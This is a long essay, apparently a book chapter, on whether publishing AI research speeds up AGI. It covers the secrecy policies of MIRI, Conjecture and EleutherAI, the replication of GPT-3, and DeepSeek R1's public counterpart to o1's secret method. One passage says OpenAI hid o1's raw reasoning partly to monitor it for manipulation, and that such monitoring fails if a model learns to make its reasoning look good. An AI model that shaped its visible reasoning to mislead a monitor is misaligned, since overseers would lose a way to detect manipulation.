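Three organisations set a default for what everyone who worked with them could publish, whereas most of the alignment researchers in the previous section decided case by case. All three considered whether publishing would bring AGI closer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, made most of its research private in 2018. Conjecture, a London company, sorted its projects into levels of secrecy in 2022. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server, worked in public and deliberately released large language models. Connor Leahy and Sid Black helped start both EleutherAI and Conjecture, which had the most open and the most secretive of these policies.

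### MIRI: private unless there is a reason to publish

MIRI studies the theory of aligning AGI. Until 2018 it published much of this work, including a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. By 2017 it had also begun looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training networks by many small adjustments, that would be easier to understand and align. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most results would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. He described no procedure for making that decision.

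Soares thought a theory of alignment might lead to more capable AI years later if it resembled probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but which the inventors of machine learning relied on. He thought MIRI should spread a theory as widely as possible if it was more like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors cannot go unnoticed. That makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Soares thought researchers could rarely tell in advance which kind of theory they had, so he wanted long delays before publishing. He added that the danger is smaller if AGI is near, because a new theory would have no time to influence how people build it.

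Soares's other reasons had more to do with productivity. He and other MIRI researchers had noticed that they avoided some lines of thought in case these led to more capable AI. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. With a private default, they could have an idea first and worry about its safety later. Soares also thought MIRI's early ideas were too confused to help outsiders much. He expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall, even though it would make recruiting, raising money and getting criticism harder.

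In December 2020 Soares reported that MIRI's new research directions had largely failed, and that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and in 2025 the two men published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI had gone from withholding its own results to asking governments to stop everyone's work. A halt would remove the problem that a rival might soon publish whatever MIRI withheld.

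### Conjecture: secret, private or public

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that could speed up AGI. An infohazard, or information hazard, is information that does harm if it spreads. The policy includes code and techniques that train networks faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in using, a published technique to train faster, because disclosing this would draw attention to the technique. That makes the policy stricter than it sounds, but it fits the history of GPT. If Howard's account is right, Radford mainly learned from ULMFiT that general pre-training works.

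Every project gets one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | All project members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other organisation | All project members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing |

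Leahy is Conjecture's coordinator and has access to every secret and private project. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret. Conjecture fires anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers, but treats honest mistakes more leniently. It was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other alignment researchers as outside judges.

Conjecture used a short calculation to justify keeping secrets even from its own staff. If each of 30 people independently keeps a secret with probability p, they all keep it with probability p³⁰. That is 74% when p is 99%, but only 21% when p is 95% and 4% when p is 90%.

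Readers of Conjecture's policy mostly objected that it would work slowly. Outsiders with no stake in a project might take months to answer, and any member can block a release, so a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. One reader pointed out that if only Leahy knew everything, he would have nobody to discuss the company's overall strategy with. Another asked for an update in six months, but noted that Conjecture might be unable to give one without leaking something.

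The rules give far more detail about who decides whether an idea is dangerous than about how to decide. Apart from the examples of faster training, they leave the judgement to project leaders and Leahy. This may be unavoidable, since Soares had found the same judgement nearly impossible to make in advance.

### EleutherAI: public, with exceptions

EleutherAI set out to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. It had no rulebook like Conjecture's. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a "public-by-default convention" under which anyone could join the server, read nearly all the discussions and offer to help. The group seriously considered each major model release, but admitted that it could not check every conversation in the same way and relied on members to be careful.

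Leahy has said that EleutherAI never meant to release everything. By his account, it would not release a model that advanced the frontier, and it delayed or withheld some discoveries because they might advance it. He has not said what they were. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives the example of a model with a quadrillion parameters, which the group would not release because nobody could know what it might be able to do.

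The largest model EleutherAI did release had 20 billion parameters. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) argued that releasing it would do little to accelerate AI, because the companies working hardest to advance AI already had stronger models and because GPT-3 had already shown the most valuable thing to know, that larger language models keep getting better. They wanted researchers who study AI ethics and alignment to be able to examine the inside of a large model. They warned that their argument depended on the circumstances of this release and did not justify every other one.

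The argument is sound for the weights, but a frontier laboratory can also learn from a weaker model's design. Google did so from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model far behind the frontier that EleutherAI released in 2021. A Transformer layer normally runs attention first and then passes the result through a second small network. GPT-J ran both on the same input at once and added the results. Google adopted this arrangement the next year in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that was among the best of its time, and reported that it made training about 15% faster at large scale. By the measure in the opening section, that speedup is worth at most five weeks at g = 4, and probably much less, because Google could easily have tried such a simple change itself.

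EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in 2023 and now has 15 staff. As other organisations began to release large models, it shifted towards studying such models. Its Pythia models come with copies saved throughout training, so researchers can follow how a model learns. It is also developing safeguards that still work after someone fine-tunes an open model. It still releases data, models and training software.

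### "Others would do it anyway"

Leahy used a version of this argument for EleutherAI. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, he called cheap models of that kind part of an "inevitable trend" that one release would not meaningfully change. Two years later, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture called it dangerous to excuse capabilities work by saying that others will soon do the same. The positions are compatible because EleutherAI was copying an ability that several companies already had, while Conjecture was mainly worried about work that creates new ones.

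Conjecture questions whether others would soon make the same discovery. Few people work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that looks obvious to one researcher may not occur to anyone else for years. Conjecture also argues that small advances matter more when they come early, and illustrates this with a hypothetical graph of exponential progress in which a slight early rise leads to dangerous AGI much sooner.

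The graph relies on an assumption that does not hold under steady exponential growth. Under steady growth, a result brings progress forward by the same ln m / ln g years whether it comes early or late. The vertical distance between the two curves grows, but the time between them stays the same until others find the result and the gap closes.

Small early advances do matter more if progress speeds itself up, as it does when AI helps with AI research. Suppose effective compute E grows at a rate of kE^(1+b), where k is a constant and b, which is above zero, sets the strength of this feedback. Growth then becomes so fast that E passes any threshold within a finite time. If T years remain before that runaway, multiplying E by m shortens them to T × m^(−b). The result therefore saves:

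T × (1 − m^(−b)) years

With m = 1.1 and b = 0.5, a 10% improvement saves about five and a half months if it comes ten years before AGI, but only five weeks if it comes two years before. Conjecture is right about this case. But the calculation assumes that nobody else would ever have found the improvement. If others would have found it after L years, they too get the benefit for the rest of the period, and the saving shrinks to:

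L × (1 − m^(−b)) years

With a lead of one year, that is 17 days, however early the result came. The values of m and b are only illustrative, but the formula shows that rediscovery can remove most of the effect. "Others would do it anyway" is therefore a good argument when L is short, and researchers who use it need evidence that L is short.

The evidence on L is mixed. Google had the ingredients of ULMFiT for 26 months without combining them. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step. Conjecture says that for a few years only a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew about the technique, and that laboratories trained their models to use it once it became widely known. The delay was probably closer to eighteen months, since GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and Google's researchers published on the technique in January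 2022. But players had discussed it openly, so the delay came from a lack of attention and careful tests, not secrecy.

Conjecture's argument has also become weaker, because it relied on there being too little competition for others to notice the same ideas. Since ChatGPT, companies have hired far more researchers and spent far more on experiments, so a rival is now more likely to be close to making the same small advance.

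Conjecture's last point is that people are biased towards capabilities work because it can bring money and prestige and satisfy their curiosity. They will therefore find plausible reasons for doing it, and any one group can go ahead without asking the others. For this reason, Conjecture wants an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment. That is a sensible precaution for a project meant to produce a more capable model, but researchers would publish very little if they applied it to every paper with a slight chance of helping to produce such a model.

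### What withholding costs

The bias can also run the other way. The 2023 LessWrong post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that frightened people doubt uncertain benefits but readily believe in uncertain harms. The title is a joke, and the author does not claim to have given up any research, but the post describes a real worry that alignment researchers were avoiding promising topics and hiding results for the sake of a minor slowdown. Anyone who works out how to build an aligned AGI will learn something about how to build AGI, so a researcher who avoids every idea with implications for capabilities may avoid the ones most likely to work. The people training the most powerful models also cannot use safety research that they never see. The argument depends on how large the slowdown would be, which the post leaves readers to estimate.

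MIRI's experience supports part of this. Its researchers held back from ideas when they expected to publish them. Secrecy was meant to fix that, but it then cut them off from colleagues elsewhere. The same LessWrong post quotes someone from MIRI who thought it had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). MIRI had feared that if its staff talked to other alignment researchers, Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's work. In hindsight, this person thought there had been too little evidence for that fear and that MIRI should have shared more.

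EleutherAI's volunteers benefited from outside criticism. Phang and colleagues report that researchers working on similar problems joined discussions to offer suggestions, and that people shared failed experiments, which rarely appear in papers. Some newcomers with little background in computer science were leading projects within weeks. Working in public also had drawbacks, since others could publish an idea without giving credit, and well-funded laboratories could carry it out faster. This is annoying for the volunteers, but it is also how accidental acceleration happens. People building AGI benefit equally from the quick feedback that makes open research productive.

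Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy has drawbacks. It estimated that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only for prompting other people's thinking, which they can't do in secret. It also expected secrecy to wear its employees down, because most of them were young immigrants whose colleagues were also their main friends. Its rules advise against bragging to romantic partners.

Independent researchers lose the most when models are closed, since they cannot train large ones themselves. When EleutherAI released its 20-billion-parameter model, the only larger model the public could use was GPT-3. Researchers had to pay to use GPT-3 and could not see its training data. Black and colleagues cite several papers that earlier open releases had made possible, including studies of how models memorise their training text.

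### Waiting for someone else to publish

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain to understand how AGI might work, proposed a compromise in a reply to the LessWrong post. If he has an idea that people will have to discover on the way to AGI, he keeps it private until someone else publishes it, though he can still think about it. He then discusses it freely and does the alignment research that depends on it. This is much milder than Leake's appeal to stop publishing alignment ideas altogether, and Byrnes does publish when he thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. He finds these decisions stressful and never knows whether he got them right, but he prefers deciding case by case to following a blanket policy.

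Under this rule, the usual excuse for publishing an idea, that others will soon publish it anyway, becomes a reason to wait. If they will, publishing now does little harm, but so does waiting. Byrnes argues in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* that waiting is better because alignment researchers have plenty of other useful problems to work on until then. When colleagues tell him that his views on how AGI will work would help their safety research, he suggests that they work on something else for now, or prepare for each possible answer.

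One commenter replied that nobody can solve an engineering problem without being allowed to talk about it. Byrnes gives a better reason to hesitate in the same essay, where he argues that conceptual research can take years and that hiring ten times as many people does not make it ten times as fast. If an alignment problem needs five years of thought and depends on a withheld idea, waiting two years for a rival to publish that idea leaves too little time to solve the problem. The rule suits ideas that greatly help capabilities and whose use for alignment can wait.

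It also assumes that someone will publish. A company that makes the discovery may keep it secret for commercial reasons. Byrnes thinks this would be good news, because the company's own safety team could use the idea while its competitors stayed behind. But outside researchers would never get their signal to start. And if AGI arrives as early as 2027, there may be no time left to publish some of the ideas people are holding back.

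### Did any of these policies delay anything?

No public evidence shows that any of the three policies delayed AGI. MIRI's is the easiest to judge because its leaders gave up on the research they had been withholding. Frontier laboratories kept using gradient descent and Transformers, and Soares had written in 2018 that machine learning researchers had no use for MIRI's theories. Publishing the work might still have given somebody a useful idea, but withholding it most likely caused almost no delay. Conjecture and EleutherAI have not described what they withheld, so outsiders cannot estimate its value.

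The effect of one of Leahy's earlier decisions is easier to check. In 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, he trained a copy as a student and planned to release it. People at MIRI helped persuade him that this would set a bad precedent, so he did not release it. About two months later, two researchers at Brown University released their own copy, and OpenAI released the original that November. Leahy's decision therefore delayed public access by about two months at most. It could not have delayed the frontier, because OpenAI already had the model.

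Withheld research is usually much harder to evaluate. Testing whether an idea works at scale requires running the experiment, and sharing the idea widely enough to do that defeats the purpose of withholding it. Researchers may also overestimate the ideas they keep secret, because those ideas get less criticism. Outsiders can't distinguish a group with a dangerous breakthrough from one that is stuck, a problem MIRI foresaw for donors.

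Organisations could measure the counterfactual lead of the ideas they withhold without revealing them. When an organisation decides to withhold an idea, it could write the idea down and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered them. Once someone else published the idea, the organisation could release the document to show how long the rest of the field had taken. Ideas that nobody rediscovered would stay hidden, so the average lead would come out too low. But even a few dozen cases would give the debate a record it lacks of how often others published a withheld idea anyway, and how soon.

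## GPT-3: how far a paper, code or weights shortened replication

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it published a paper describing the model's design and training settings but withheld the weights, training code and data. Groups that wanted a similar model had to rebuild the missing pieces, which makes it possible to compare how much each piece would have helped them. Ben Cottier, then a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, attempted this comparison in its *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022).

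Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight other models in detail, including DeepMind's Gopher, Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT-175B and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. He called a model GPT-3-like if its developers had trained it to predict text using at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used for GPT-3. Seven of the nine qualified, and a wider survey found 13 such models by September 2022.

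He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly reading public sources, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. For most quantities he gives a best guess and a range he thought was 90% likely to contain the true value. Few of these numbers are measurements, and he warns that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition.

He was concerned with "transformative AI", which he defines in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world and AGI by what a system can do, but the question about publication is the same for both.

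### Who caught up, and when

| Finished training | Model | Developer | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About October 2019 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | – |
| About October 2020 | PanGu-alpha | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and others | Worse |
| December 2020 | Gopher | DeepMind | Better |
| About June 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Similar |
| About July 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | Probably similar |
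| About September 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | Probably similar |
| About November 2021 | PaLM | Google | Better |
| January 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Worse |
| January 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | Similar or worse |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | Similar or worse |

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of OpenAI announcing GPT-3, but kept it secret for another year. Meta was the first to publish a deliberate copy, OPT-175B, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which Cottier counted as a match. He later commented that if he were starting again, he probably wouldn't class it as a successful replication. An open-weights model that fully matched GPT-3 therefore took longer than 23 months.

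Meta's project to build the model took about 78 days, including 33 for the training run, and Meta published the result four months after training ended. The project must therefore have started about sixteen months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, so a company of Meta's size evidently took much longer to decide to build the model than to build it.

Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, or $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Meta paid about $1.7 million for its final run and $6 million in total, mainly because Nvidia's newer chips did up to six times as much work for the same price. Smaller groups were short of chips. EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3 stopped at 20 billion parameters because CoreWeave, the cloud company that lent it GPUs for free, could not supply enough of them. Sid Black, the model's main developer, estimated a 40–50% chance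 that his team could have succeeded with enough GPUs.

### What code, data and settings were worth

| Item | Who it affected | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, withheld | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
| Training code, withheld | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
| Data and code to prepare it, withheld | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |
| Training settings, published | EleutherAI | 1 month saved | 0–3 months |
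| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, released in 2022 | People building applications | Half a month gained | 0–2 months |
| News of GPT-3 and its results | Google and DeepMind | 6 months gained | 1–18 months |

EleutherAI worked on its training code for over a year, mostly with part-time volunteers. OpenAI's decision to withhold its code and data delayed the group by only about three months, even if the two delays did not overlap. With both, EleutherAI would still have lacked the chips. Meta was delayed less because it had more engineers and more experience.

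Developers usually run many small trials to find good training settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of each batch of text. EleutherAI copied its settings from the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford its own search. In his summary, Cottier estimates that this saved a month, but elsewhere he estimates two weeks. He also estimates that publishing the settings saves anyone copying a model like GPT-3 about 8% of the compute, with an interval of 1–20%.

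In the opening section's terms, an 8% saving means m = 1.09, or about three weeks at g = 4 and nine days at g = 28. Only a group copying the model gains this time, because a frontier laboratory with a different model in mind still has to run most of its own trials.

Withholding the code also achieved less than it might have, because Nvidia published a substitute. Its Megatron-LM software, first released in 2019, splits the training of a large model across many GPUs. In April 2021 Nvidia's researchers and their collaborators published a paper on doing this with thousands of GPUs. AI21 Labs, Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all used the software. Nvidia sells the chips, so it profits when more people train large models. A laboratory that withholds its code is relying on companies with quite different interests to do the same. Cottier calls the general pattern a diffusion cascade, in which one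 group keeps a model closed, others publish tools, data and smaller models, and eventually a third group has everything it needs to replicate the closed model.

### Open weights came too late to help the leaders

For two years after GPT-3's announcement, nobody outside the developers could download a similar model. Meta then gave OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it, and two months later BigScience released BLOOM to everyone. By that time Google and DeepMind had trained better models, and Cottier found no sign that either lab gained anything from the releases.

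He thinks earlier release would have made little difference to them. A larger model normally has to start from fresh weights, so having a smaller one saves no training. The hard parts were getting the chips and keeping thousands of them working together, and the weights don't show how to do either. He makes a similar argument about code, and was 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more late speeds up the leading developers' next models by no more than a month, because they have their own code.

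Applications are different, because researchers who have the weights can adapt a model cheaply and study its internals. Cottier expected the releases to at least double the amount of such research, but he estimated that this would advance performance on practical tasks by only half a month. Many people could already use GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid online service, and other open models were about to appear, so each release only gave researchers an open model sooner than they would otherwise have had one.

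### Knowing that it works

The estimate for news of GPT-3 itself is by far the largest in the table. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for such a model, but hadn't realized how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve as they get larger.

OpenAI had published part of that insight four months earlier, in January 2020, when its researchers showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and compute. Other laboratories could use this to forecast a much larger model's error, but they had no proof that such a model would be useful. GPT-3 used about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2 and could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

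A simple calculation shows why such news can be worth more than a recipe. Suppose a laboratory expects a project like GPT-3 to cost $49 million and to have a 20% chance of working. The project makes sense only if success would be worth more than $245 million. A recipe with good training settings would cut the cost by 8%, which lowers that threshold to $225 million. Learning that a rival has succeeded might raise the chance to 90%, which lowers it to $54 million. The probabilities are invented, but with them a recipe would have to cut the cost by about 78% to have the same effect as the news. Radford's reaction to ULMFiT, if Howard remembers it correctly, is a smaller example of this effect.

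DeepMind's behaviour fits this account fairly well. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun to scale up language models before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind was the laboratory paying the most attention, and it caught up first. Google took about eighteen months to catch up. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. She also said that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise, which counts against the idea that Google's researchers learned much from it. Her two remarks are compatible if the researchers expected larger models to work and the people who controlled the budget needed convincing.

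Chinese laboratories also moved quickly. Within about five months of the announcement, Huawei and its partners had trained PanGu-alpha, which had 207 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. But they trained it on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, and used about a sixth of the compute, so it did not match GPT-3 despite having more parameters. Cottier could not tell whether they had run out of time or money or hit a technical fault. Inspur and Baidu did not train models with about as much compute as GPT-3 until the second half of 2021.

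This is weaker evidence than the reactions of Google and DeepMind, because the paper gave the Chinese laboratories GPT-3's results and much of the method at once, and nobody can tell which they needed more. The speed with which PanGu-alpha appeared suggests that its developers decided to try almost immediately.

### Was it the paper?

OpenAI tried to keep the GPT-3 paper quiet by avoiding hype, discussing the model's weaknesses and publishing no blog post. It also delayed publication, partly out of concern about speeding up AGI. Cottier guesses that OpenAI could have published the paper four months sooner, and that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months sooner.

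For about seven weeks after the paper appeared, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July, when people with early access to OpenAI's online service began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working computer code. Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, this publicity and inside knowledge that had reached other laboratories earlier. If rivals were responding mainly to the demonstrations, withholding the paper would have delayed them only until the product launch, because selling access to a model reveals that it works even if the company keeps its methods secret.

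The figure of six months is also softer than it looks. Cottier began by asking when people would have expected a model like GPT-3, and combined three answers:

- The average growth of training compute before GPT-3 pointed to a date about 25 months later than the real one. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- The most expensive models of the time had run about ten times above that trend. Allowing for this, GPT-3 was only two months early. He gave this 50%.
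- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory guessed that GPT-3 had pushed others in this direction about a year early. He gave this 20%.

He lowered the weighted average of 11 months to six, partly because of Turc's remarks and partly because interest in large language models had been growing since GPT and BERT. He also uses six months as his estimate of how long anyone else would have taken to discover a model like GPT-3, so the match between the two figures is not evidence for either. A lead of two months would fit his evidence nearly as well as one of a year.

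### How the benefit came back to the frontier

OpenAI learned nothing from its own paper, so the publication could not directly advance the laboratory that was then in front. It could do so indirectly, by helping rivals who later discovered something that OpenAI could use. DeepMind did exactly that in March 2022, when it published a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text. Its researchers had trained many models and fitted this formula to their prediction error:

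error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The first term is error that no amount of training removes, the second comes from the model's limited size, and the third comes from the limited amount of text. For GPT-3, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25, so OpenAI had built a model far too large for the text it used. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Cottier calculates that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would reach the same error as GPT-3 with a third of the compute.

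A factor of three amounts to nine and a half months at g = 4 and four months at g = 28, far more than for any of the code, data or settings in the table. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains up to 2023 to two advances, and this rule is one of them. If news of GPT-3 brought DeepMind's work on large models forward by six months, it may also have brought the rule forward by up to six months, and anyone could read the rule once it was published.

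The second formula in the opening section gives a rough estimate of the lasting effect. If the lead was six months (L = 0.5) and a fifth (a guess) of the frontier's progress during that time depended on rivals having heard about GPT-3, AGI would come about five weeks sooner. Cottier's interval of 1–18 months for the lead would make that six days to three and a half months.

### Products, safety and capabilities

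*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reached a conclusion much like Cottier's about open weights. It mainly examines whether some future models would be too dangerous to release, but it also considers how much release speeds up three kinds of progress. Integration progress is finding new uses for a model and building it into products. Safety progress is research on making models reliable and understanding their behaviour. Capability progress is building more powerful systems, and the paper describes its goal as AGI.

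They judged that open release helps integration most, since many more people can adapt the model and test it in their own software. It helps capabilities less, because few groups outside the leading laboratories had the money, data and staff to build a new model of this kind. In 2023 the compute alone cost $10–100 million, and they cited a projection of $1–10 billion within a few years. They expected frontier advances to come almost entirely from the leading laboratories.

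But Seger and colleagues also describe two ways in which open release helps the frontier. Outsiders try many approaches, and the large laboratories can adopt whatever works, which is how Muon got from a public contest to trillion-parameter models. Outsiders also learn skills on open models, and the laboratories can then hire them, as OpenAI hired Keller Jordan.

They are less enthusiastic about the safety benefits of openness than many of its supporters. Interpretability researchers need full access to a model's weights, but in 2023 their methods did not yet work well on the largest models, and many academics lacked the hardware to run them. Researchers who only test a model's answers can often do so through an online service.

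This agreement with Cottier is not independent confirmation. Seger and colleagues thank him for comments, and one of their co-authors was his manager at Rethink Priorities. They also did not measure how much acceleration any release caused.

Their classification may also understate how much open release speeds up AGI. They count fine-tuning as integration, on the grounds that it builds on abilities a model already has. Laboratories have since made models much more capable by fine-tuning them with reinforcement learning, so an outsider's improvement to fine-tuning may now be what frontier laboratories want. Integration also earns money, which can bring AGI closer in the way Habryka described for ChatGPT.

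### How far the estimates carry over

Cottier's results come from one kind of model at a time when compute was the main obstacle. Copies came much faster where compute was less of an obstacle. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stable Diffusion, a rival with open weights, was available that August. Cottier notes that Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and used chips about six times as efficient, so training it cost roughly 1/36 as much. GPT-2, which was also far cheaper to train than GPT-3, spread faster as well. In such cases, missing code or data could be what delays a copier.

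The study also covers only what people published or built, but employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and publication rules don't prevent that. Former OpenAI staff who had worked on GPT-3 founded Anthropic in 2021, and one reader of the study guessed that they had matched the model within about six months.

Cottier's finding on open weights depended on a delay of two years, but the best open models now trail the closed ones by only a few months. A frontier laboratory could learn something about a rival's methods from weights that recent, although a laboratory that is ahead still has little reason to build on them. The value of detail in papers has probably risen too. Saving 8% of the compute was worth around half a million dollars to someone copying GPT-3 in 2022, but would be worth $80 million on a billion-dollar training run. All nine developers in Cottier's sample published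 their model's design and training settings, but laboratories have since recognized the value of such details. The leading three have become more secretive, as he was 70% confident they would, and outsiders no longer know which optimizers they use.

In 2020, GPT-3 showed that larger models work. Some laboratories had the means to build them but had not made it a priority. They have since spent many billions of dollars on the assumption that larger models work, so another demonstration would hardly change their plans. To influence them as GPT-3 did, a rival would have to show that a different way of using compute works.

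## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: a secret method and its open counterpart

In September 2024, OpenAI showed with its new model, o1, that a different way of using compute does work. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and it did better the longer it reasoned. OpenAI published the results but kept the method secret. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with its weights and a paper on how to train it. DeepSeek is trying to build AGI, so R1 isn't evidence about accidental acceleration by people with other aims. It does show how long a secret method can last and what rivals gain when someone publishes an equivalent.

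### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning for o1's ability. Its main evidence is two graphs showing that o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, rose steadily with the compute used to train the model and with the compute it used on each answer. An earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts per problem.

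OpenAI did not describe the algorithm or the problems used to train o1, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It hid the raw reasoning partly for "competitive advantage" and partly because it wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation. Such monitoring works only if nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good. Hiding the reasoning also stopped rivals from fine-tuning their own models to imitate it.

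Outsiders had to guess how o1 worked. Some suspected that it searched through many possible steps, as a chess computer does, or that a second network graded each step.

### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any human-written examples of reasoning:

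1. The model gets 32 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and writes 16 answers to each.
2. A program scores every answer. It compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, and runs code against a set of tests. Answers also earn credit for keeping the reasoning in a marked section.
3. The training program compares each answer's score with the scores of the other 15 answers to the same problem.
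4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely, then starts again with new problems.

DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times. The last two steps are an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek had published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1. If an answer has score r, its advantage A is:

A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

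Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the model. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

For each answer, training then tries to increase this quantity:

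min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − βD

Here ρ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip function keeps ρ within set limits, so there is no added benefit from a very large change in one round. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized, much as in RLHF.

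PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, needs another network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which means keeping two copies of the model in memory rather than three, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of words, and it began to go back over its own steps, although nobody had taught it to. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning. It used reward models, as in RLHF, only for qualities that a program cannot check.

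| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

The companies reported these results themselves. OpenAI's figures come from its September announcement, when only o1-preview was on sale. R1 did better than o1 at mathematics and programming contests and worse at science.

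### How much time secrecy bought

R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. The first open copy of GPT-3 had taken more than five times as long.

OpenAI's secrecy about the method probably accounts for only part of the 130 days. DeepSeek did not release V3 until December 2024, so even with full instructions from OpenAI it would have had to wait for that model or use a weaker one. It also already had the algorithm, GRPO, and had used it on V3 and its predecessor (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). But it had lacked a reason to expect so much from GRPO, which in early 2024 had raised a small model's score on competition mathematics from 46.8% to just 51.7%. OpenAI's graphs showed that much more training of this general kind, with much longer answers, was worth paying for. As with GPT-3, learning that the approach worked probably helped rivals more than the missing details would have.

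DeepSeek may also have had unintended help from OpenAI's models. It says the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by those models, but that it did not collect them on purpose. The answers could have taught V3 something about solving problems, but not o1's raw reasoning, which OpenAI never showed to users. R1-Zero's results suggest a rival did not need that reasoning.

OpenAI still kept its lead, announcing o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1. The 130 days also exclude the time OpenAI spent using the method before it told anyone. Keeping the whole project quiet until the launch may have extended OpenAI's lead more than withholding the method afterwards did.

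### What R1's publication added

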